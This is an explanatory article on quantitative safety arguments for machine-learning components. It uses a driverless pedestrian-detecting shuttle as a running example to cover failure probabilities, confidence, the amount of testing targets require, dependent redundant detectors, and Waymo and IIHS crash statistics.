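# Open problems in quantitative safety arguments for machine learning, and the research on each

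## What a quantitative safety argument claims

A quantitative safety argument is an argument that a system's dangerous failures occur less often than a stated rate, together with a statement of how confident an assessor may be in that claim. It is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether to license a system. Safety cases have become harder to write since engineers began to give these systems learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that recognises objects in camera images.

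Driverless vehicles now come under the same kind of regime. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must document a safety case for the whole driving task, test in simulation, on tracks and in the real world, and keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase that someone then has to turn into a number.

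### A shuttle and its safety case

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop between a railway station and a hospital. A camera feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians, and the shuttle brakes when the detector reports somebody in its path. Each encounter with a person who is in the shuttle's path or about to step into it is called a demand, and the detector fails on a demand if it does not report that person in time for the shuttle to brake. The safety argument claims, with 95% confidence, that the detector's probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. False alarms would need a separate claim, since hard braking can injure passengers. If the shuttle meets 200 such people a day, a detector exactly at the limit will miss one about every fifty days, so the rest of the safety case has to show that something else, perhaps a laser scanner, catches most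 of those misses.

Safety engineers usually draw such a case as a diagram, in one of two notations. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), every claim is a goal. Engineers break each goal into sub-goals and record how they did so as a strategy. They continue until a solution, meaning a piece of evidence such as a test report, supports each sub-goal. Other boxes record the context and assumptions. The Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation (CAE) has similar parts with plainer names, and adds the side-claim, an assumption that needs its own justification.

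Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, begin such a diagram with the claim that the system is "acceptably safe". This is too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting them makes it safe enough. They then divide the requirements into qualitative and quantitative ones, and the quantitative ones into requirements on single components. For the shuttle, one branch ends at the detector's 1 in 10,000 requirement. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a safety case for a similar component, the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system.

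### Why the claim is a probability

With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do and trace each requirement into the code. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine learning typically replaces the detailed specification with data sets, from which the model learns its behaviour. Any written requirements that remain tend to lack detail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example "detect a pedestrian in the road", which doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the detector must still see one, or how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it behaves unsafely.

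Burton writes the ideal requirement as a contract: for every input that satisfies the assumptions about the environment, the output satisfies the guarantees. Nobody can prove that even a well-refined requirement holds for every image a street might produce, because a single high-definition frame contains over six million values. A weaker contract therefore requires the guarantees to hold for at least a set proportion of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, with each input weighted by its probability. For the shuttle, that proportion would be 0.9999.

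Dong and colleagues derive the same kind of claim from the network's behaviour. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, but its answers to new images are so hard to predict that its errors look random from outside. They conclude that a claim about such a component has to be probabilistic to capture this uncertainty. A safety case can also include a non-numerical argument that the developers have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats this and the numerical target as separate lines of argument, though one safety case can contain both.

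### Failure probability

The definition comes from conventional reliability engineering, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, carry it over to classifiers:

$$\text{failure probability} = \sum_{x} I(x) \times Op(x)$$

Here x runs over all possible inputs. The failure indicator I(x) equals 1 if the component fails on x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability that x will be the next input in real use. The sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the component fails. Safety standards call this the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. Dong and colleagues call their version pmi, the probability of misclassification per random input, and write an integral where Zhao and colleagues write a sum, because they treat the inputs as continuous. Both equal the fraction of failures in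 an endless series of demands drawn independently from the profile.

"Wrong" means different from the ground truth, the correct output for that input. Only dangerous errors should count in a safety claim. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green affects safety but mistaking green for red only hurts performance.

Invented figures can illustrate the formula. Suppose that 90% of the shuttle's encounters happen in daylight with the person in full view, and the detector misses 1 in 100,000 of those. Another 9% happen at dusk or in rain, where it misses 1 in 5,000. The last 1% involve somebody half hidden behind a parked car at night, where it misses 1 in 200. Multiplying each share by its miss rate and adding gives 0.9 + 1.8 + 5.0 = 7.7 misses per 100,000 encounters, which is within the limit of 10. If the operator extends the evening timetable, so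 that the night-time share rises to 2% and the daylight share falls to 89%, the total becomes about 12.7 per 100,000 and the claim is false, even though the network has not changed. A failure probability depends on both the detector and how it is used, so a figure quoted without its operational profile means very little.

### Confidence

The claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 is either true of the shuttle or false, and nobody will ever know for certain which. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make this point about dependability claims in general: there will always be doubts about the assumptions in the reasoning and about the validity of the evidence. They would treat those doubts as a probability as well. The 95% in the shuttle's claim is a probability of that sort, the one an assessor gives to the claim being true once the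 evidence is in:

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le 10^{-4} \mid \text{evidence}) \ge 0.95$$

Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory, meaning chance in the world, such as which people step out in front of the shuttle and when. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, lies in the assessor's knowledge. Another month of testing without a failure can raise the assessor's confidence, but only a change to the detector or its use can change the failure probability. The assessor's belief about the failure probability is called the prior before the tests and the posterior afterwards. In classical statistics, 95% confidence refers to how often a procedure would give a correct interval if repeated many times, rather than to the strength of an assessor's belief.

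The bound and the confidence don't limit how bad the detector could be if the claim is false. In the worst case consistent with both numbers, the assessor puts the remaining 5% of belief on a detector that misses everybody, and the chance of a miss at the next encounter is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. No assessor would believe that of a detector that had passed a serious test, but the reason lies in the rest of the evidence, which is missing from an argument that includes only the bound and the confidence.

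### The case against giving software a failure probability

Some experienced engineers think quantitative safety arguments for software are a mistake. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not corrode or fatigue, so statistics developed for hardware do not fit it. Standards differ on this. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, allows statistical evidence about software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not allow safety assessments to use failure rates for software as they do for hardware.

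They mainly dispute the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each have the same chance of failure regardless of earlier results. One counterexample is a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and then is certain to fail when the counter wraps round to zero. Another is a program that mishandles leap days. If started on March 1, 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and fails the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each does not show what one copy will do in its second hour. They propose instead using formal methods to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, with testing or simulation as a back-up where needed. They also cite nearly thirty years of airline service in which no fatal loss of a passenger aircraft was caused by DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements.

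Littlewood (2015) gave a short reply before Daniels and Tudor's paper appeared, in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. He agrees that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will arrive, and the probability describes that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) answer the objections in more detail in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. They call the leap-day program a case of misuse, because the testers never sampled the dates on which the program would run. Whether trials are independent with a constant chance of failure is a question of model validity, and the answer differs from system to system. On the amount of testing needed, they concede that no feasible test can show before service that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. But many safety systems don't need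 to be nearly that reliable. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, because the reactor had other protection as well, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this target. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that citing thirty years of safe flying is itself an informal statistical argument.

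*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives the conditions that the counterexamples violate. The assessor must define a trial with a known starting state and two definite outcomes. The chance of success must be the same in every trial and must not depend on earlier trials. For instance, clearing the memory before each run stops the counter from carrying over between runs.

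The defenders of probability have the better argument on the principle, though Daniels and Tudor are right that the assumptions fail easily and that people forget to check them. Their alternative is weaker for a learned detector than for avionics. A proof needs a specification to check the program against, and nobody has fully specified what a pedestrian looks like. Even in aviation software, where engineers write the requirements out in full, Daniels and Tudor name them as the weak link. In one respect, learned components fit the statistical model better than most software does. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no internal state, and an image classifier with fixed weights typically keeps none between images. A tracker that follows a person across many frames does keep state, so the assessor would have to show that it starts each encounter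 afresh.

### The premises of the shuttle's argument

The claim about the shuttle depends on more than Ladkin's conditions. The full argument has six premises, and machine learning makes each of them harder to defend.

1. The target is right: a detector that meets it makes the shuttle safe enough. There is no complete specification from which to derive the number, and an encounter that defeats the detector may well defeat a learned back-up too.
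2. The prior is justified: the assessor had good grounds for the beliefs held before testing. For ordinary software, proofs and disciplined development can supply such grounds, but nobody has a general rule that turns good training practice into a failure probability.
3. The tests represent real use. Any test set covers only a sliver of the possible images, and developers often balance their data across categories where real life does not.
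4. The testers recognise failures, and the demands are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. People use learning for tasks whose correct answers they cannot write down as a rule, so checking a result usually takes a human label, and images from one drive resemble each other.
5. The environment and the system stay as tested. A network may depend on features of its training streets that nobody noticed and that do not last, and retraining can alter its behaviour anywhere.
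6. The assessor combines different kinds of evidence soundly. Road tests, simulations and robustness checks, which ask whether small changes to an input alter the output, may all rest on the same data and labels and so err together.

On the last of these, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns assessors not to pool evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure, and whether each piece is valid under the same conditions. This warning applies directly to the shuttle. An error in any of the six can leave the arithmetic looking correct. The calculation for the evening timetable was correct both times, and only its input shares had changed.

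### Where the list of open challenges comes from

Most of the open problems behind these premises come from two papers. Zhao and colleagues built a safety argument for neural networks that stay fixed in operation. The assessor first gains some initial confidence in a bound on the failure probability from development evidence, such as a formal check of robustness. Failure-free operation then raises that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in which the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend and takes the worst result over all priors that fit them. Where the argument depends on something Zhao and colleagues could not establish, they flag it as an open challenge and cite research that might help.

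| Open challenge | Research that might help | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a target for each of two redundant channels, when one hard demand can defeat both | Models of pairs in which one channel is hardware-only or possibly perfect; fault injection | 1 |
| Combinations of prior belief and desired conclusion for which CBI has no theorem yet | Continuing work on CBI theorems | 2 |
| Linking development activities other than robustness verification to a failure probability | Expert judgement; records of networks developed in a similar way | 2 |
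| Operational profiles that change | A conservative treatment by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo from 2017, which could be fitted to CBI | 3, 5 |
| Successive demands that depend on each other | Earlier studies of the effect, which Zhao's group expects to be negligible when failures are rare | 4 |
| A failure probability that changes after an update or a move to a new environment | An extension of CBI to priors over several failure probabilities at once | 5 |
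| How far to trust the assumptions behind a verification result | Methods for eliciting expert judgement; statistics on how reliable verification tools are | 2, 6 |

The entries differ in how much they offer. For the changed profile, there was a worked-out method that still had to be adapted. The belief that dependence is negligible was unsupported, and the paper calls for further studies of it, preferably conservative ones. On trust in verification assumptions, the paper says that the problem affects every decision based on a safety case, which is fair but does not help the assessor of the shuttle.

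Dong and colleagues, a team that shares three members with the first, came to the subject from measurement. Their method divides the input space into small regions, estimates how often the network errs in each, and weights the results by the operational profile. Making it work uncovered what they call the inherent difficulties of assessing the reliability of machine learning, and they put five of them as questions:

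- How can one learn the operational profile accurately when the input space may have very many dimensions and the data are sparse?
- How can one build an accurate test oracle, a means of determining the ground truth, for example from the labels that people have already given to the training data?
- How are inputs distributed within one small region, where perhaps only slight natural variations such as lighting occur?
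- How can one evaluate robustness in a small region efficiently, given that the inputs that fool the network are normally rare, and how can one reduce the risk that such an input brings?
- How can one sample regions from an enormous population on a limited budget, without bias and with a proper account of the uncertainty?

The first question falls under premise 3 and the second under premise 4. The other three arise when an assessor tries to turn robustness checks into a failure probability, a step that Zhao and colleagues had illustrated only with inputs along a line. Dong and colleagues call their answers practical compromises. They expect the work to be easier for driverless cars than for other applications, because developers have millions of miles of road data. However, a new shuttle on its own loop would start with far less data.

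The two teams overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, but other work offers some support. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists challenges in probabilistic assessment, including how to get from a probability measured on a data set to one that holds in the real environment, which is premise 3. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, still has to deal with rare events, failure rates that change over time and shifting uncertainty.

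Both lists help least with Premise 1. Zhao and colleagues ask how to divide a target between channels once one has been set. Dong and colleagues look for the target itself. They report that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components, and that no commonly acknowledged practice had replaced them. Their most promising candidate was a comparison with average human performance, but they found that this might fail for the underwater robot in their case study, because records of how well human divers do the same work may not exist.

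## Choosing the target and the amount of testing it needs

### How much risk is tolerable

The limit of 1 in 10,000 on the shuttle's detector should follow from a decision about how much harm the whole shuttle may cause. Engineers then divide that allowance among the shuttle's parts. Engineering cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare that decision to setting a speed limit, since a society that picks one accepts the accidents that will still happen at that speed. They also point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, gives a figure for acceptable risk.

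Regulators in older industries have principles for choosing a safety target, and Dong and colleagues describe several. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the developer must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost an unreasonable amount. French railway law requires a new system to be globally at least equivalent (GALE), meaning at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators apply a similar test to medical devices. The principle of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the natural death rate of the people least likely to die. European railway engineers have used the rate for children aged 5 to 15, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allowed a single technical system to add at most 1 in 100,000 a year.

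These principles lead to different requirements for the shuttle. ALARP doesn't set a numerical target. A developer could spend everything that is reasonable on a detector and still have one that misses too many people, so regulators who use ALARP also set a maximum risk that applies regardless of cost. GALE does provide a number, but it depends on what the shuttle replaces. If the town would otherwise run a bus, the shuttle must be at least as safe as a bus. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders. That figure covers people on board, so a target for pedestrians would need separate statistics.

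Most work on driverless cars uses the average human driver as the benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, warns that a vehicle with a lower crash rate than this average isn't necessarily safe. The robotaxi company Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but only in tests of collision avoidance. Waymo cannot work out a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Some developers aim much higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions goals of being 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

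To match average human drivers, the shuttle could have a crash that injures a pedestrian only about once every 2.9 million miles. That rate comes from Waymo's estimate that average drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the 271.3 million miles its driverless cars have driven in five American urban areas. A detector exactly at its limit misses somebody every fifty days, or every 5,000 miles if the shuttle covers 100 miles a day. By this rough calculation, the laser scanner, the pedestrians' own reactions and luck would together have to prevent an injury in all but about 1 in 580 of those misses.

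The technical standards do not settle the matter either, and only the oldest of the four most relevant ones fixes any failure rates.

| Standard | What it covers | What it requires in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electronic systems in general | Failure limits for each of four safety integrity levels |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | No fixed limit; developers choose safety performance indicators and track them |
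| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise when a function is inadequate although nothing has broken | Acceptance criteria and validation targets, whose values the developer must choose and justify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No fixed failure rate; developers derive requirements for the AI component and argue that it meets them |

For a safety function in frequent use, the loosest level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest requires fewer than one per 100 million. If the shuttle runs ten hours a day, a detector at its limit misses somebody every 500 hours, 200 times as often as the loosest level allows. The limits apply to the whole safety function, so the system could still meet them if the laser scanner detects enough of the people the detector misses. For the software inside that function, the standard mostly prescribes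 development methods, which are stricter at each level and assume that a person wrote the program.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

Dong and colleagues used a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables to show how to derive a component target from a system target. They began with properties that the people involved in a mission would want, such as no collisions and a safe distance from every asset. They then carried out a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each data flow in the system and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For example, a misclassification can cause the object detector to send a wrong value to the path planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection.

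The next step is to describe each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence. Logic gates join these chains into a fault tree. In the published example, the top event is the loss of a safe distance to an asset, and a misclassification is one of the basic events at the bottom. Any one input to an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, so the probabilities of rare inputs roughly add. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

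Suppose, using invented figures, that the operator tolerates losing the safe distance on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and allots half of this risk to misclassification and half to everything else, such as a failed thruster. Acoustic guidance, a safeguard from the hazard study, can correct the course after a misclassification, but fails 1 time in 100. Both the classifier and the guidance must fail for a misclassification to cause the loss of safe distance (an AND gate), so the classifier may be wrong on 1 approach in 200. Without the guidance, the limit would be 1 in 20,000. Engineers try several such divisions to find a practical one, and may have to retrain the classifier more than once before it meets its limit.

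The hundredfold reduction depends on the camera and the sonar failing independently, but a cable half buried in silt might give the camera a poor image and the sonar a poor echo at the same time.

### Two detectors that fail together

The same problem arises if the shuttle has two detectors and brakes when either one detects a pedestrian. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million, a hundred times better than the target.

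Now suppose that 1% of demands are hard, such as a person stepping out from behind a van at night, and that each detector fails on 9% of these. Hard demands then contribute 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 to each detector's failure probability, and easy demands contribute the remaining 0.0001, so each detector still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. Even if nothing else connects their failures, both detectors fail on 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 of all demands, or about 8 in 100,000. This is 81 times the rate for independent detectors and barely meets the target. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this increase.

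The general rule comes from work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985, which Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended in 1989:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here p is each detector's overall failure probability and θ is its chance of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to fail on the same kinds of demand. In principle it can be negative, if one detector does well where the other does badly, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts. Experience with ordinary software suggests that it is more likely to be positive. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported running a million test cases on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were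 independent. Two neural networks trained on the same streets and the same labels have more in common than those programs did.

An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can claim only that the pair fails no more often than its better member, which here fails 1 time in 1,000. Researchers have found several ways to support a stronger claim, each with a drawback. In the IEC 61508 method for hardware, engineers assume that a fixed fraction of one channel's failures, typically a few per cent, will also affect the other. The fraction in the worked example is 8%, but the standard's figures come from experience with hardware and do not apply to neural networks.

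Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a stronger bound in 2012 for pairs in which one channel is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous faults. The assessor estimates the probability that this channel has such a fault and multiplies it by the failure probability of the complicated channel. For example, if the detector fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the scanner's stopping program has any dangerous fault, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which a faulty program fails whenever the detector does. The assessor can multiply the two probabilities because the program either has a fault or does not before the shuttle meets anybody, and a hard demand cannot change that. The approach fits Zhao and colleagues' proposal to rest much of the safety argument for driverless cars on a simple subsystem without machine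 learning that engineers can verify by conventional means.

This bound does not help with two learned detectors, because no assessor could seriously give either one a good chance of being perfect. It also does not cover mud on the scanner. The 1 in 100 figure is also a judgement about a program before it has been in service, and it needs the same kind of justification as a prior. The remaining option is to test the two detectors together and count the demands on which both fail. This needs no assumption about dependence between them, but it takes as much testing as it would to show that a single detector meets the target set for the pair.

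### How many demands without a failure

The amount follows from a short calculation. If a detector fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a detector that is worse than the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

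For p = 0.0001 this gives 29,956 demands. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a handy approximation is 3 divided by p.

| Limit on failure probability | Demands without a failure, 95% confidence | Time at 200 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 41 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 41,000 years |

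This is confidence in the classical sense, whereas the claim about the shuttle concerns an assessor's belief. The two require almost the same number of demands if the assessor starts out regarding every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That assessor would need 29,955. Better prior evidence can reduce the number, if the assessor can justify it.

For the shuttle, 150 days of testing is feasible, especially with several vehicles collecting encounters and a safety driver on board. But good detectors often fail the test. The detector described earlier, with 7.7 misses per 100,000 encounters, meets the target but has only a 10% chance of completing 29,956 demands without a miss. A detector ten times better than the limit would still fail about one time in four. Testers can plan from the start to allow one miss, which requires about 47,400 demands. They cannot simply keep testing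 after an unexpected miss until the detector passes, because each extra chance makes a bad detector more likely to pass.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

The obstacle in the last row of the table has been known since 1993, when two papers identified it through different arguments. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what an assessor can justifiably believe. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and then watches a system run for a thousand hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another thousand without failure. Being confident of a billion hours would therefore require watching for roughly a billion hours, or 114,000 years. They also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems, and found none of it strong enough to make up for the shortfall in testing. Littlewood and Strigini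 called such requirements "ultra-high reliability", as Zhao and colleagues recount.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways to reduce the testing needed. They showed that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, still require far too much testing. Building a system from several separately written programs helps only if the programs fail independently, and an experiment to show this at such low failure rates would take as long as the test it was supposed to replace.

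Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to cars in 2016. The American traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula above, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

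These results show that nobody can demonstrate such a level of safety by testing before service, though a system may still be that safe. A developer can avoid this limit by setting targets for components that need not be ultra-reliable on their own, as with the shuttle's 1 in 10,000, but the argument then relies on the fault tree and its assumptions about dependence.

### A certificate for one in a billion

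Levy and Perl nevertheless propose a certificate at this level. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then takes correctly classified images, makes many slightly disturbed versions of each, and estimates how often a disturbance changes the system's answer. Hoeffding's inequality converts the average of these estimates into an upper limit on the failure probability. Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They note that the developer can calculate the required number of samples in advance.

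They do not work it out for the example. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the true average p exceeds the measured one by t or more:

$$\Pr(p \ge \hat{p} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2t^2}$$

Even if no disturbance changes an answer, so that the measured average is zero, t can be at most one in a billion. The formula then gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer checking a million a second about 73,000 years. For the same claim, the failure-free formula gives about 5 × 10⁹ images, which the same computer could check in less than an hour and a half. However, somebody would first have to collect that many independent images with reliable labels.

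The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including ones that vary widely, so it doesn't use the fact that a very rare event has hardly any variance. Its sample size therefore grows with the square of 1/p, while the failure-free number grows only in proportion to 1/p. For the shuttle's target at 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound would need 150 million images instead of 29,956. At a target of one in a billion, no model could pass. Levy and Perl concede that the bound is very conservative, and say that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

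A tighter inequality would solve the sample-size problem, but others would remain. The limit comes from aviation, where it applies per hour of flight, but Levy and Perl compare it with a probability per disturbed image, and a camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour. The method also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes. The estimate for each image relies on fitting a bell curve to the network's confidence scores. Levy and Perl cite a check of this estimate against exact counts, on a language model given text with typing errors, where it was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times the limit they want to certify. Their separation of the public choice of a limit from the technical check is sensible, and would work just as well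 with a testable limit.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, hundreds of millions of driverless miles were hypothetical. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would have passed RAND's 275 million in early July.

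| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require from driverless-car operators. The human figures come from police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Both exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Within each area, the company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary between districts. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage is only available as an annual average. It raises the human figure for injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes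 that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

IIHS checked the comparison with a different method. Teoh and colleagues took the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read each description, keeping only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excluded many minor scrapes. Waymo had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers on the same kinds of road. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles.

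Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, as the study acknowledges. The study is also less independent of Waymo than it looks, because both the mileage and the crash descriptions come from the company. No other operator publishes enough mileage for anyone to repeat the study, so the results don't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed vehicles were empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This must lower the injury figures somewhat. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much as injuries. Crashes that injured pedestrians, who are outside the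 car, are down by 93%. This is convincing evidence that the cars reduce injuries, but it doesn't show how much of the 82% reduction comes from empty seats.

The figures for serious injuries are based on far fewer events. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. A count of 3 could occur by chance even if the true average were nearly 9, but 9 would still be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo lists the severity of a crash as unknown when it cannot obtain the police report in time. If a few of these crashes were serious, the count could double, but dozens would have to be serious to bring it near the human level.

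The same claim is much weaker for single cities. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because the company has had none in any of them. In Los Angeles, the benchmark predicts about 10 such crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. In Austin it predicts 3.6, and the chance is about 3%. In Atlanta it predicts only 1.9, and the chance is about 15%.

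The data don't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the RAND rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would average about 1 fatal crash over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would average about 6. At most one fatal crash over that distance would show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would be slightly too many.

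These results are averages over past driving, during which the cars changed many times. Waymo pools all of its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough to launch, and treats the crash record as a check afterwards. If the whole fleet ran one unchanged release, Waymo could show that its rate of serious-injury crashes was below the benchmark after about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks, without such a crash. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, or eight months, and a newer release may well have replaced the tested one by then.

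## Justifying the prior

### How test results change a belief

After some months without a miss, the shuttle's assessor still has to decide how far to trust the detector. Bayes' rule gives the procedure. The assessor starts with a prior, which spreads a total belief of 1 over all the failure probabilities the detector might have. The assessor multiplies the belief in each failure probability x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that such a detector gets through n independent demands without a miss, then rescales everything so that it adds up to 1 again. Confidence in a limit p is the share of belief that ends up at or below p:

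$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le p \mid n \text{ demands, no failure}) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f is the prior. Suppose the shuttle has met 10,000 people without a miss. A detector that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would have had about 1 chance in 22,000 of achieving that record, so the assessor can disregard it. A detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 37% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often would have had a 90% chance. Clean results quickly rule out bad detectors, but they barely separate an adequate detector from one slightly too weak. How the assessor divides belief between those two depends mostly on the prior.

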